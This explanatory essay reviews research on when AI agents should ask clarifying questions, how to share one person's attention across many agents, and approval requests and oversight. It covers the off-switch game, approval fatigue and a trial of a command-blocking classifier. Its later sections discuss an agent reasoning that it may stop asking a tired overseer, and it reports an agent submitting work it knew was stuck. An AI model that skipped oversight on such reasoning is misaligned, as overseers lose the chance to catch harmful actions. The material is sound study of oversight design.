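The drop is steeper than it would be in most work because an agent fails the whole benchmark task if it misses one gap. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Newer models may also do better. In the customer-service tests, GPT-6-Astra gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as GPT-5.4.

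The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and carried on with wrong assumptions. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A better uncertainty estimate would therefore not fix every missed question, because an agent can detect a gap and still not ask about it.

Training helped with both problems. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model learned to find more gaps with fewer wasted questions, and training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks. Without the final reward, a question is worth asking under this scheme whenever it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. That threshold doesn't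 depend on how busy the person is or how serious the gap is.

### When in a task an answer still helps

A budget doesn't determine when the agent should use its questions. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They took 84 tasks with missing information and supplied it at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the number of steps a fully informed agent would take. The agents could not ask questions, so the results don't depend on how well they noticed that information was missing.

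The table shows the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts, for two of the three benchmarks.

| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools: the goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Using tools: an input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
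| Repairing code: the goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Repairing code: an input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the tool tasks, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through got nearly all the benefit of knowing it from the start. At 30%, they got only a quarter of the benefit. One task needed a file in a spreadsheet format, and agents that learned this halfway through had often already built their work around another format. The value of learning missing inputs, such as which database table to use, fell more gradually, partly because agents could find some of them by exploring.

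Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results don't support this as a general rule. In the code tasks, goals and inputs supplied 90% of the way through still raised success by 25 and 12 percentage points, respectively. The clearest loss, based on 28 combinations of task and model, was for inputs supplied at 90% in the tool tasks. On the third benchmark, which simulates office work, the timing of goal information had no reliable effect, perhaps because agents usually failed even with full information. The evidence supports asking about goals early but doesn't show that asking late does harm.

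Because an answer can lose value as a task proceeds, an agent can be justified in asking now even if interrupting the person later would cost less. Suppose a completed task is worth $20 to the office worker, and answers change its chance of success as they did in the tool tasks. Interrupting her now, 10% of the way through the task, costs $3. By the 30% point she will be doing light work, and a question will cost $0.50.

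| Question about | Net value of asking now | Net value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | $7.60 − $3.00 = $4.60 | $2.00 − $0.50 = $1.50 |
| An input | $2.60 − $3.00 = −$0.40 | $0.60 − $0.50 = $0.10 |

The agent should interrupt her about the goal and hold the question about the input.

In 300 further sessions on the office tasks, agents could ask when they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task had information missing and the prompt warned of this, so asking in about half of the sessions is not clearly too much, although Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". GPT-5.2's questions may still have been poor, since it succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Claude.

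An agent can't ask every question at the start, because some gaps appear only once it starts work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task but no access to the database, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. A sensible compromise is to explore without changing anything, then ask about the goal before building on a guess. The assistant therefore has to open the relevant files and calendars, as well as reread the office worker's instructions, to find its questions before she leaves for a meeting.

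### How far to trust simulated users

The customer-service tests and HiL-Bench both used language models in place of users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people who played customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, one of the benchmarks Zhang and colleagues adapted. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

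The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information early and seldom expressed uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else without complaint, while people were more likely to object. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people. The simulators also rated agents too highly, so their ratings are a poor guide to how annoying a question is. More capable language models were not reliably better at imitating users.

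The more a simulated customer volunteers, the less useful an agent's questions appear. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the instructions to their simulated customers. With GPT-6-Astra and a cap of one, the memory-guided review raised reward by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmarks' original instructions. Caps reduced attention cost in both cases, so the evidence that they save attention is stronger than the evidence that the review chooses better questions.

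The choice of model that simulates the user can affect results as much as a cap. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that it changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points on τ-bench's retail tasks. By comparison, a cap of one lowered reward by 7.1 points in the customer-service tests. Comparing policies with the same simulator removes some of this error, but a designer can't correct the rest by subtracting a constant, because tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were also least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a budget chosen in simulation may suit those users less well.

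The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were also role-playing from written instructions about what they wanted. Real users may not have decided yet. The office worker might have no idea how long the Helsinki call should last. She might also ignore the question, or lose patience at the third one, which a constant penalty per question doesn't capture. A designer could record how often real users leave questions unanswered, say they don't know, or later correct their replies, and then make the simulated users do each at the same rate.

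## Sharing one person's attention among several agents

An office worker with four agents may come out of a meeting to find four questions waiting, and while she answers one, the other three agents have to wait. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. They conclude that human attention had become the bottleneck on the agents' output.

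### How long agents wait for people

Interactive sessions at Anthropic sat idle about 80% of the time, but accounts of the study describe this figure differently. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as the share of elapsed session time that agents spent waiting for human input. *Fortune*'s own summary of that article calls it a share of session delays, which could be a much shorter time. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) describes it as time spent waiting for a person to answer.

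None of these descriptions makes clear whether idle time includes the hours after an agent has finished and is only waiting for a new task. If it does, a finished session left open over lunch would count as waiting. In Anthropic's earlier sample of Claude Code turns, 59% of stops were to offer a choice, clarify a request or get approval, so much of the waiting may be for answers rather than new tasks, although the sample counted stops and did not measure how long they lasted.

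The meaning of the six-to-one ratio also depends on the definition. If the six agent hours exclude idle time, employees had about 30 hours of sessions open for every hour they worked. If the six hours include idle time, the agents were active for only about 1.2 of them.

Even knowing exactly how much of the time agents sit idle would not show that employees were running too many of them. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes between questions, and the office worker takes 2 minutes to answer each one. She can keep six agents going without a queue if their questions are evenly spaced. With 25 agents, she would be answering constantly, but each agent would get an answer only every 50 minutes and sit idle 80% of the time. A single agent would also be idle 80% of the time if she went away for 40 minutes after each 10 minutes of its work. Fewer questions would reduce the waiting with 25 agents,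 but the single agent would need to ask its questions before she leaves.

Agents can also wait for machines. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed agents that built 11 features of a phone app in one night. The model was working only 26% of the time, although another agent approved the plans and gave the instructions. The rest included test runs, builds and waiting for a message.

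Answering questions is only part of the load on Anthropic's employees. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports estimates of how long people would need to read everything their agents write in a week. The estimates are 12 hours in marketing, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is about two and a half times the number of hours in a week. These figures assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and are upper limits on the reading required, since nobody needs to read every word an agent produces.

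Employees have started building tools to manage their agents, including an agent that sorts other agents' requests. The share of interactive sessions spent on this work rose from 10% to 22%. One engineer compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. Hochstein also points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm if nobody needs its work until next week.

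Few people outside the AI companies manage many agents yet. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines one week's use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, in June 2026. About 64% of users with individual accounts and 67% of those with organisational accounts never ran two agents at once. Among OpenAI employees, 11% never did, and 29% ran five or more at once at some point.

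Johnston and colleagues counted agents as concurrent if their work overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and recorded each user's peak for the week. Someone who peaked at five may therefore have managed one or two most of the time. On the day the researchers examined, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours, while those of the top 1% of employees ran for about 71 hours or more, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. These totals leave out gaps longer than 30 minutes, which are mostly waits for the user, so they can't confirm or contradict the 80% at Anthropic.

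### When one agent should search and when it should ask

An agent can shorten the queue by finding an answer itself. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang and colleagues model this choice for any number of agents that share one person. In each time period, an agent can either search its records for a missing fact or do work that doesn't depend on that fact. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. In each period, the person is available with probability a and, if available, can answer one question.

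The model prices four things separately:

| Symbol | What it costs |
|---|---|
| w | Each period in which a task remains unfinished |
| c | Each search |
| κ | Each notification that a question is waiting |
| η | Each answer, in the person's time |

Separating the notification from the answer matters because a withdrawn question has already disturbed the person but saves the time needed to answer it.

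An agent doesn't know whether its records contain the fact. Let p be the probability that they do, and α the probability that a single search finds it if so. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)ᵏ)

Suppose one of the office worker's agents is choosing a supplier, has no other work to do, and doesn't know the latest acceptable delivery date. Each period of delay costs $1, an answer from her costs $1, and a search of her old emails costs 10 cents. She is available in half of the periods. There is a 60% chance that the emails contain the date, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two, and 8% after three.

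Once the agent has asked, it should keep searching whenever she is unavailable, as long as:

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves $3, of which $1 is for sparing her from answering and $2 is for avoiding an average wait of two periods. After four failures, the next search has a 4.3% chance of success, so its expected value is 13 cents and the agent should try again. After five, the expected value is only 7 cents, which is less than the search costs.

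Whether the agent should search before asking depends on the cost of the notification. Excluding that cost, asking immediately and searching while she is unavailable costs $2.48 on average. Searching once first, and asking only if that fails, costs $2.96, because she might have been free to answer during that first search. Searching first therefore adds 48 cents but has a 30% chance of making the notification unnecessary, so the agent should do it only if a notification costs more than $1.60 (48 cents divided by 0.30).

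| Cost of notifying her | Failed searches before the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| Up to $1.60 | None |
| $1.60 to $3.06 | One |
| $3.06 to $5.96 | Two |
| $5.96 to $11.72 | Three |

If notifying the person costs $1.50, the agent should ask immediately. At $3 it should ask after one failed search, and at $8 after three. In the earlier examples, interrupting the office worker cost $3 when she was concentrating and $0.50 when she was doing light work, so the agent should ask after one failed search if she is concentrating and immediately if she is doing light work.

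Hochstein's point about idle agents changes these answers considerably. If a period of delay costs 10 cents instead of $1, the agent should make four unsuccessful searches before it pays $3 to notify her. A company that overestimates the cost of idle agents will interrupt its employees too early.

### Why a busier agent may ask sooner

Giving an agent more useful work can lead it to ask the person more questions, as the earlier example of a blocked agent showed. An agent with nothing else to do would waste the time it spent waiting for a reply, so it may as well search for the answer itself. If it has other work, searching delays that work, so it has more reason to ask the person and keep working while it waits.

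In that example, this reversal happens only when the search has a 42% to 52.5% chance of success. Below that range an agent should ask first, and above it an agent should search first, whether or not it has other work. But when Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra period of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings they tried.

Letting agents withdraw questions can have a similar effect, because an agent that asks early can still take the question back. In the earlier example, this lowered the total cost only slightly, but the cost to the task and the cost to the person changed very unevenly.

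| Cost | Agent can't search after asking | Agent can search and withdraw its question |
|---|---|---|
| Delay and searches | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| Notifications and answers | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Total | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The best policy now takes 75% more of the person's attention, and the gain would disappear if that attention cost 7% more than the designer assumed. Withdrawal lowered the total cost in all the settings with repeated searches but raised the number of answers in only 19% to 40% of them, so it usually doesn't burden the person more. Still, a designer should report attention separately as well as the total cost.

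The model also assigns no penalty to withdrawing a question. If the office worker has already opened an old contract to look for the delivery date when the question disappears from her screen, she has wasted that effort. An interface could lock a question once she starts to answer it.

### Which question to answer first

Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that scores each waiting question separately can always put the questions in the best order, because the best order depends on which other questions are waiting. Such a rule might score a question on its urgency and how likely the agent is to find the answer itself, and the office worker would then answer the question with the highest score.

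Their example has three tasks. In the office worker's version, agent A is holding up a client's order, agent B is preparing a report and agent C is planning a team lunch. None of the agents has other work to do. The office worker can answer one question per period, and one search is enough to find out whether an agent's records contain the answer it needs. Each notification costs 5 cents, each answer costs another 5 cents and each search costs 1 cent.

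| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A: the client's order | $4.00 | 75% |
| B: the report | $1.00 | 10% |
| C: the lunch | $0.50 | 0% |

With only A and B waiting, she should answer A first. Both tasks lose a period whatever she does, which costs $5. If she answers A first, B's agent searches in the meantime and has a 90% chance of still needing her, which would cost another $1.10. The expected total is $6.10, including the first answer and the search. If she answers B first, A's agent has only a 25% chance of still needing her, but answering it would then cost another $4.10. The expected total is slightly higher, at about $6.14.

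Adding C reverses the order. C's agent can't find its answer, so it will need her regardless. If she answers A first, there is a 90% chance that B will still need her in the next period and C will have to wait for it, compared with a 25% chance that C will have to wait for A if she answers B first. Answering B first therefore saves C an average of 0.65 periods, worth 32.5 cents, which outweighs the 3.5 cents it loses on A and B. The total cost is $7.36, compared with $7.65 for answering A first and $7.86 for answering C first.

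Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score calculated from each task alone would have to rank A above B and B above A. An assistant that asked each agent how urgent its question was and sorted the replies would have the same problem. Knowing that A's order is urgent isn't enough, because A's agent will probably solve its own problem while she deals with B.

A simple score may still be good enough in practice. It loses less than 4% in this example, and Wang and colleagues find that approximate scores can work well if they adjust for how scarce attention is across the whole system. Sorting by the cost of delay is optimal when every question needs the person and no agent has other work.

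### A price for each pair of tasks

Finding the best plan exactly becomes impractical beyond a few tasks, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues approximate it with what they call the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the lowest possible cost for each task if it had a person to itself, and then for each pair of tasks if they shared a person. The difference is the price of sharing:

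price of sharing = cost of the pair − cost of the first task alone − cost of the second task alone

For example, suppose two agents can't work until a person answers their questions, and they can't find the answers themselves. The person is available half the time. Delay costs $4 a period for one task and $1 a period for the other. The person should answer the question for the $4 task first. The $1 task then waits two extra periods on average, so the price of sharing is $2.

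The policy estimates the future cost of a set of tasks by adding the costs of the individual tasks and the costs assigned to all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest combined immediate and estimated future cost. A plan specifies which question to submit, which to answer if the person is available, and which agents should search. In the example with A, B and C, at most two questions remain after the office worker answers one. The estimates for two tasks are exact, so the policy correctly starts with B.

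The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still need information. If only the person can answer the remaining questions, its cost is at most twice the optimum. An agent has a real choice between searching and asking only when searches can still succeed, and Wang and colleagues have no general guarantee for those cases. They can check how close the policy is to optimal in a particular case, but the check takes about as much computation as finding the best plan.

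They therefore compared the policy with the optimum in 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. In the table, "Each agent on its own" means that each agent decides whether to search or ask without considering how its question would delay the others.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| Each agent on its own | 1.2% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 31% | 236% |
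| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% |

The pairwise policy's average cost is 18% to 31% lower than that of the three simple rules, but only 1.1% lower than when each agent makes a careful decision on its own. With a handful of agents, most of the benefit therefore comes from weighing whether to search or ask the person, and coordination adds little.

Coordination becomes more useful as the queue grows. In simulations, it saved 2.3% compared with letting agents decide on their own when there were four tasks, and 12.1% when there were 48. Coordinated agents searched more and asked less, because a successful search also frees the person to answer another agent's question. With 48 tasks, the person answered about five fewer questions.

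Wang and colleagues also tested the policy on agents that ran on the model gpt-6.1-sol and handled four purchases at a time. Each agent had to extract suppliers' quotes, calculate the full cost of each and choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver by a deadline the agent wasn't given. A search returned six documents. One might contain the deadline, and the others were decoys, such as old drafts and requirements for other purchases. A script played the person and always gave the right deadline.

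| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Each agent on its own | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The gain from coordination was clear only in the last row, where the person's time was scarce and search costs were high. A search there had a 24% chance of success. For an agent on its own, success would save about 4.5 in waiting and answering, so the search was worth roughly 1.1, less than its cost of 1.5. But success would also spare another agent an average wait of four periods, which raised the search's value to about 2 if we ignore the agents' other work. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches for each set of four purchases, while agents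 deciding on their own made none.

The saving in that row averaged 11.2% but varied widely between the ten sets (standard deviation 27.2%), because costs depended mostly on when the person happened to be available. The model predicts a saving of 9.4%, which makes the result more credible than the ten sets alone would.

The agents made no mistakes in any of the 1,920 steps of extracting quotes, calculating costs and choosing suppliers. They also always recognised whether a search had found the deadline. The experiment therefore tests the coordination rule on its own. Searching would be less attractive if agents mistook an old draft for the real deadline, and the pairwise policy relies most on searching when the person's attention is scarce.

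### One operator and many robots

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem, in which one operator helps several partly autonomous robots. Wang and colleagues describe three approaches. In 2022, Dahiya and colleagues treated the problem as a "restless bandit", in which a decision-maker chooses which of several processes to attend to while all of them keep changing. They found conditions under which the operator can choose which robot to help using a score calculated separately for each one. In the same year, Cai and colleagues scheduled help for robots that could finish alone but would finish faster with assistance, assuming the length of each job was known. In 2024, Costen and colleagues had robots bid for help in a system that also learned how well the operator performed.

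Scoring robots individually can work in that setting, but the same approach fails in the example with A, B and C, mainly because a software agent can resolve its own need for help. A's search may succeed while the office worker is answering B, which would shorten the queue without her helping A. Searching also interrupts the agent's other work, whereas the agent can keep working while it waits for her answer. A method designed for robots may not account for either effect.

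The robotics work by Costen and colleagues, though, allows for uncertainty about the operator's skill, which the shared-attention model leaves out. As early as 2002, Scerri and colleagues modelled agents that could take back control if a person was slow to respond, which gives an agent an option besides searching or waiting.

### What the model leaves out

An agent in the shared-attention model can only search, work or wait for an answer, so it can't act on a guess. The assistant with the Helsinki call, for example, can't book the likelier time and correct it later. The model can therefore help decide when to ask questions and in what order, but not whether a question is worth asking. This limitation matters when staff are short. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, can then adjust when its customer-service agents hand over to people. Such a change shortens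 the queue, but if the agents respond by guessing, customers suffer when the guesses are wrong.

The person's answers are also assumed to be always correct. Suppose instead that one answer in ten is wrong, and that the agent notices only when the work fails and then asks again. The person would give about 11% more answers for the same number of questions, and each repeat would delay the other agents in the queue. People who hurry to clear a long queue may make more mistakes, which would lengthen it further.

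Wang and colleagues tested the policy with wrong values for the person's availability and for the chances that a search will succeed. On average, its cost rose from 0.10% above the optimum to no more than 0.74% above, but in the worst case it was 10.3% above. When the value for availability was too low, agents deciding on their own did better. A company without good records of how often people respond might start with the simpler policy, especially if each person has only a few agents.

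People also tend to be available in stretches. The model treats availability in each period as independent, so someone available half the time answers a single question in two periods on average. If the office worker instead alternated between ten periods at her desk and ten in meetings, a question that arose at a random time would take 3.75 periods on average. Agents should therefore have their questions ready when she returns. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is a limitation, and add that people often answer several questions in one sitting.

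The model also leaves out the cost of switching between subjects. In the example with A, B and C, suppose that the office worker already has the client's order open and that each switch to a different task has a fixed cost. Answering A first would require 1.9 switches on average, and answering B first would require 2.25. If a switch costs more than about 83 cents, A should come first after all. Grouping questions by project may therefore work better than following the pairwise policy exactly, particularly when the delay costs are similar.

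Finally, the policy counts the fortieth answer of the day as no more of a burden than the first, so nothing in it spreads questions out or stops them when the person is tired. Any limit has to apply to the total number of interruptions the person receives, because ten agents limited to three questions each could still ask thirty.

The same model could sort approval requests, with some changes. An agent can't find permission in its records, so the chance of a successful search is zero and every request needs the person. If the agents have no other work, the best policy under the model is to answer the request whose delay would do the most harm first. But in the model, an answer's only value is that it ends a wait, so a quick "yes" is worth as much as a careful one. The model would therefore show no loss from approval fatigue, even if the overseer had stopped reading the requests.

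## Asking an overseer for approval

The office worker's assistant has drafted a contract for a client and asks her permission to send it. She clicks "yes" without opening the attachment, and the assistant sends the contract. The request was supposed to give her a chance to notice a mistake, such as another client's prices in the contract.

The person who answers a clarifying question is usually the one who benefits from the answer, but a mistaken action can harm people outside the exchange. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the contract contains another client's prices, and that sending it with them would cost the office worker $20 and her clients $80. A check that always caught the mistake would be worth $5. An assistant that counted only her losses would value the check at $1, and would send the contract unchecked if interrupting her cost $3.

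If the agent asks for approval only when it has doubts, the overseer never gets to review the mistakes it makes confidently. But asking about everything causes approval fatigue, which makes her answers less reliable.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the decision to defer as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but is uncertain of the action's value, U, to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human.

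Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The gain from waiting is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

The first term is the expected value with the human's check, and the second is the best the robot can do alone, by acting or by switching itself off. A perfectly rational human allows the action only if it would do her good, so the robot keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's own best choice, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could help or harm her. As before, this gain is the value of information, here the information in the human's decision.

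In the original game, asking costs nothing. To add a cost and an imperfect overseer, suppose an action gains g with probability p and otherwise loses b. The overseer refuses a share r of the harmful actions, which is her catch rate, and a share f of the good ones. If acting is better than doing nothing, the net gain from asking is:

(1 − p) × b × r − p × g × f − c

If an action is worth +1 with probability 0.95 and −10 otherwise, acting without asking has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. If the overseer approves every good action and rejects a fraction r of bad ones, asking first adds 0.5 × r, before subtracting the interruption cost c. This gain ranges from 0 for an overseer who approves everything to 0.5 for one who makes no mistakes.

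The overseer's reliability matters even more when the stakes are higher. If the harmful outcome is worth −30, acting without a check has an expected value of −0.55, so the agent should not act unless it can ask. Asking is better than doing nothing only if the overseer's catch rate is above about 37%. Below that rate, the agent should not take the action even with her approval.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allow for human error. They assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and that an overseer approves an action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and a higher β means more noise. This overseer refuses a harmful action more than half the time, however large β is. But an overseer with approval fatigue approves nearly everything, including actions that could do great harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)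 extends the game to any pattern of human error and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

Another result in the original paper does apply to a fatigued overseer. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. If the robot expects the action to be good and the overseer approves everything, both terms are zero, and any cost of asking makes the request a net loss.

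An agent that follows this reasoning will sometimes bypass its overseer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. By the same logic, an agent that believes its overseer is tired should stop asking her. Not asking may be correct for a single action, but it leaves the agent to judge both her reliability and its own.

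An overconfident agent will undervalue the overseer's check, just as an overconfident assistant undervalues a question about the Helsinki call. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that such an agent will be difficult to correct. But in their model, an agent that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants does less useful work, so making it doubt everything is not a solution.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

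In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews the agent's commands in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes a trial that compared auto mode with human review.

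A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The table applies these catch rates to the example where asking adds 0.5 × r.

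| Reviewer | Catch rate | Gain from asking, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect overseer | 100% | 0.500 |
| Automated check | 89% | 0.445 |
| Tester early in a session | about 17% | 0.085 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 0.068 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 0.025 |

If one unit is worth $10, a perfect overseer's check is worth $5, so the agent should interrupt the office worker even when she is concentrating, which costs $3. If she is no more careful than the average tester, her check is worth 68 cents, and the agent should ask only when she is doing light work, which costs 50 cents. After 50 prompts, her check is worth 25 cents, less than the cost of either interruption.

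These figures assume that the reviewer never refuses a good action. A reviewer who refused 3% of good actions would lose 0.0285 of the value, leaving about 0.04 of the average tester's 0.068.

The trial also shows that a person would add little to the automated check. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

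Testers had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on a live product. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the trial couldn't measure how well people catch an action that looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the project. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when its agent can work longer without stopping.

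Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure the overall rate of harm in either mode.

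Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so this rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading. A designer therefore can't use the approval rate to estimate how often overseers catch requests they should refuse, and has to test them with such requests.

### How extra requests weaken the answer

Suppose an agent makes ten risky requests, each like the one in the example, and the overseer catches 80% of the harmful actions. A cautious designer then adds forty requests about trivial actions, each of which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10. The overseer starts approving requests without checking them carefully, and her catch rate falls to 30%. These numbers are invented.

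| | Catch rate | Value of checking the risky actions | Value of checking the trivial actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten risky requests | 0.8 | 4.0 | – |
| Ten risky and forty trivial requests | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

The designer has lost 2.5 to gain 0.12, before counting the overseer's time. An agent that values each request separately would miss this loss, because the harm appears in the answers to other requests. The full cost of a request is therefore:

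c + fall in catch rate × expected harm from the other requests

In the example, each trivial request lowers the catch rate by 0.0125 on average, and the ten risky actions would do an expected 5 units of harm without a check. Each trivial request therefore adds about 0.06 units of expected harm from the risky actions, even if answering it takes no time.

The Claude Code trial suggests that the catch rate falls from about 17% early in a session to 5% after at least 50 prompts. Testers who reached that many prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, so repetition might not explain the whole difference. Older research on warnings and alerts helps separate the possible causes.

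In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked students to install and rank three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. The researchers told them never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and used a quiz to check that they knew the rule. The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average.

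At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance refused 76%. The researchers assigned the designs at random, so boredom with the study can't easily explain the gap between the groups, though it may explain part of the decline in both. Refusals also recovered somewhat after a day without warnings, which suggests that rest can help an overseer.

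Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined more than 1.2 million clinical reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine, shown to 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

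But acceptance of six new reminders did not decline steadily after their introduction, as it should have if clinicians simply became used to seeing them. Ancker and colleagues conclude that cutting repeated reminders is a promising way to reduce alert fatigue. Their study compared clinicians without assigning reminders at random, so other differences between clinicians could explain some of the pattern. For approval requests, the results suggest that a new colour or layout might slow the decline, but that the designer should first remove requests that give the overseer no new information.

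People heed some warnings. For *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings in ordinary use. Firefox users continued past a tenth of malware and phishing warnings and a third of warnings about insecure connections, while Chrome users continued past 70.2% of insecure-connection warnings. The researchers, quoted in WeLiveSecurity (2013), offered two possible explanations, that users were ignoring valid warnings or that Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones. Either way, a warning that people see often and seldom find useful is a poor model for an approval request.

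A system can repeat fewer requests by remembering earlier answers. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, studied how long a browser should remember that someone has dismissed a warning, and found that eight major browsers had four different policies. If the user considers a warning a false alarm, showing it again makes the browser seem less trustworthy and adds no security. An agent could similarly remember for a week that it has permission to send drafts to one named colleague, but it should not treat that as permission to send them to a client.

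Timing also matters for approvals. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. An agent that can safely wait should therefore hold an approval request until a breakpoint in the overseer's work, as it would a clarifying question. Otherwise the overseer may approve a harmful action just to get back to her work.

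### Whether agents wear down their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents erode the abilities overseers need, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers have to follow a fast stream of plans, tool calls and results while trying to finish their own work. They begin to approve requests by habit. As the agent takes over more of the work, they also get less practice at it and become less able to recognise mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem with industrial control systems an irony of automation.

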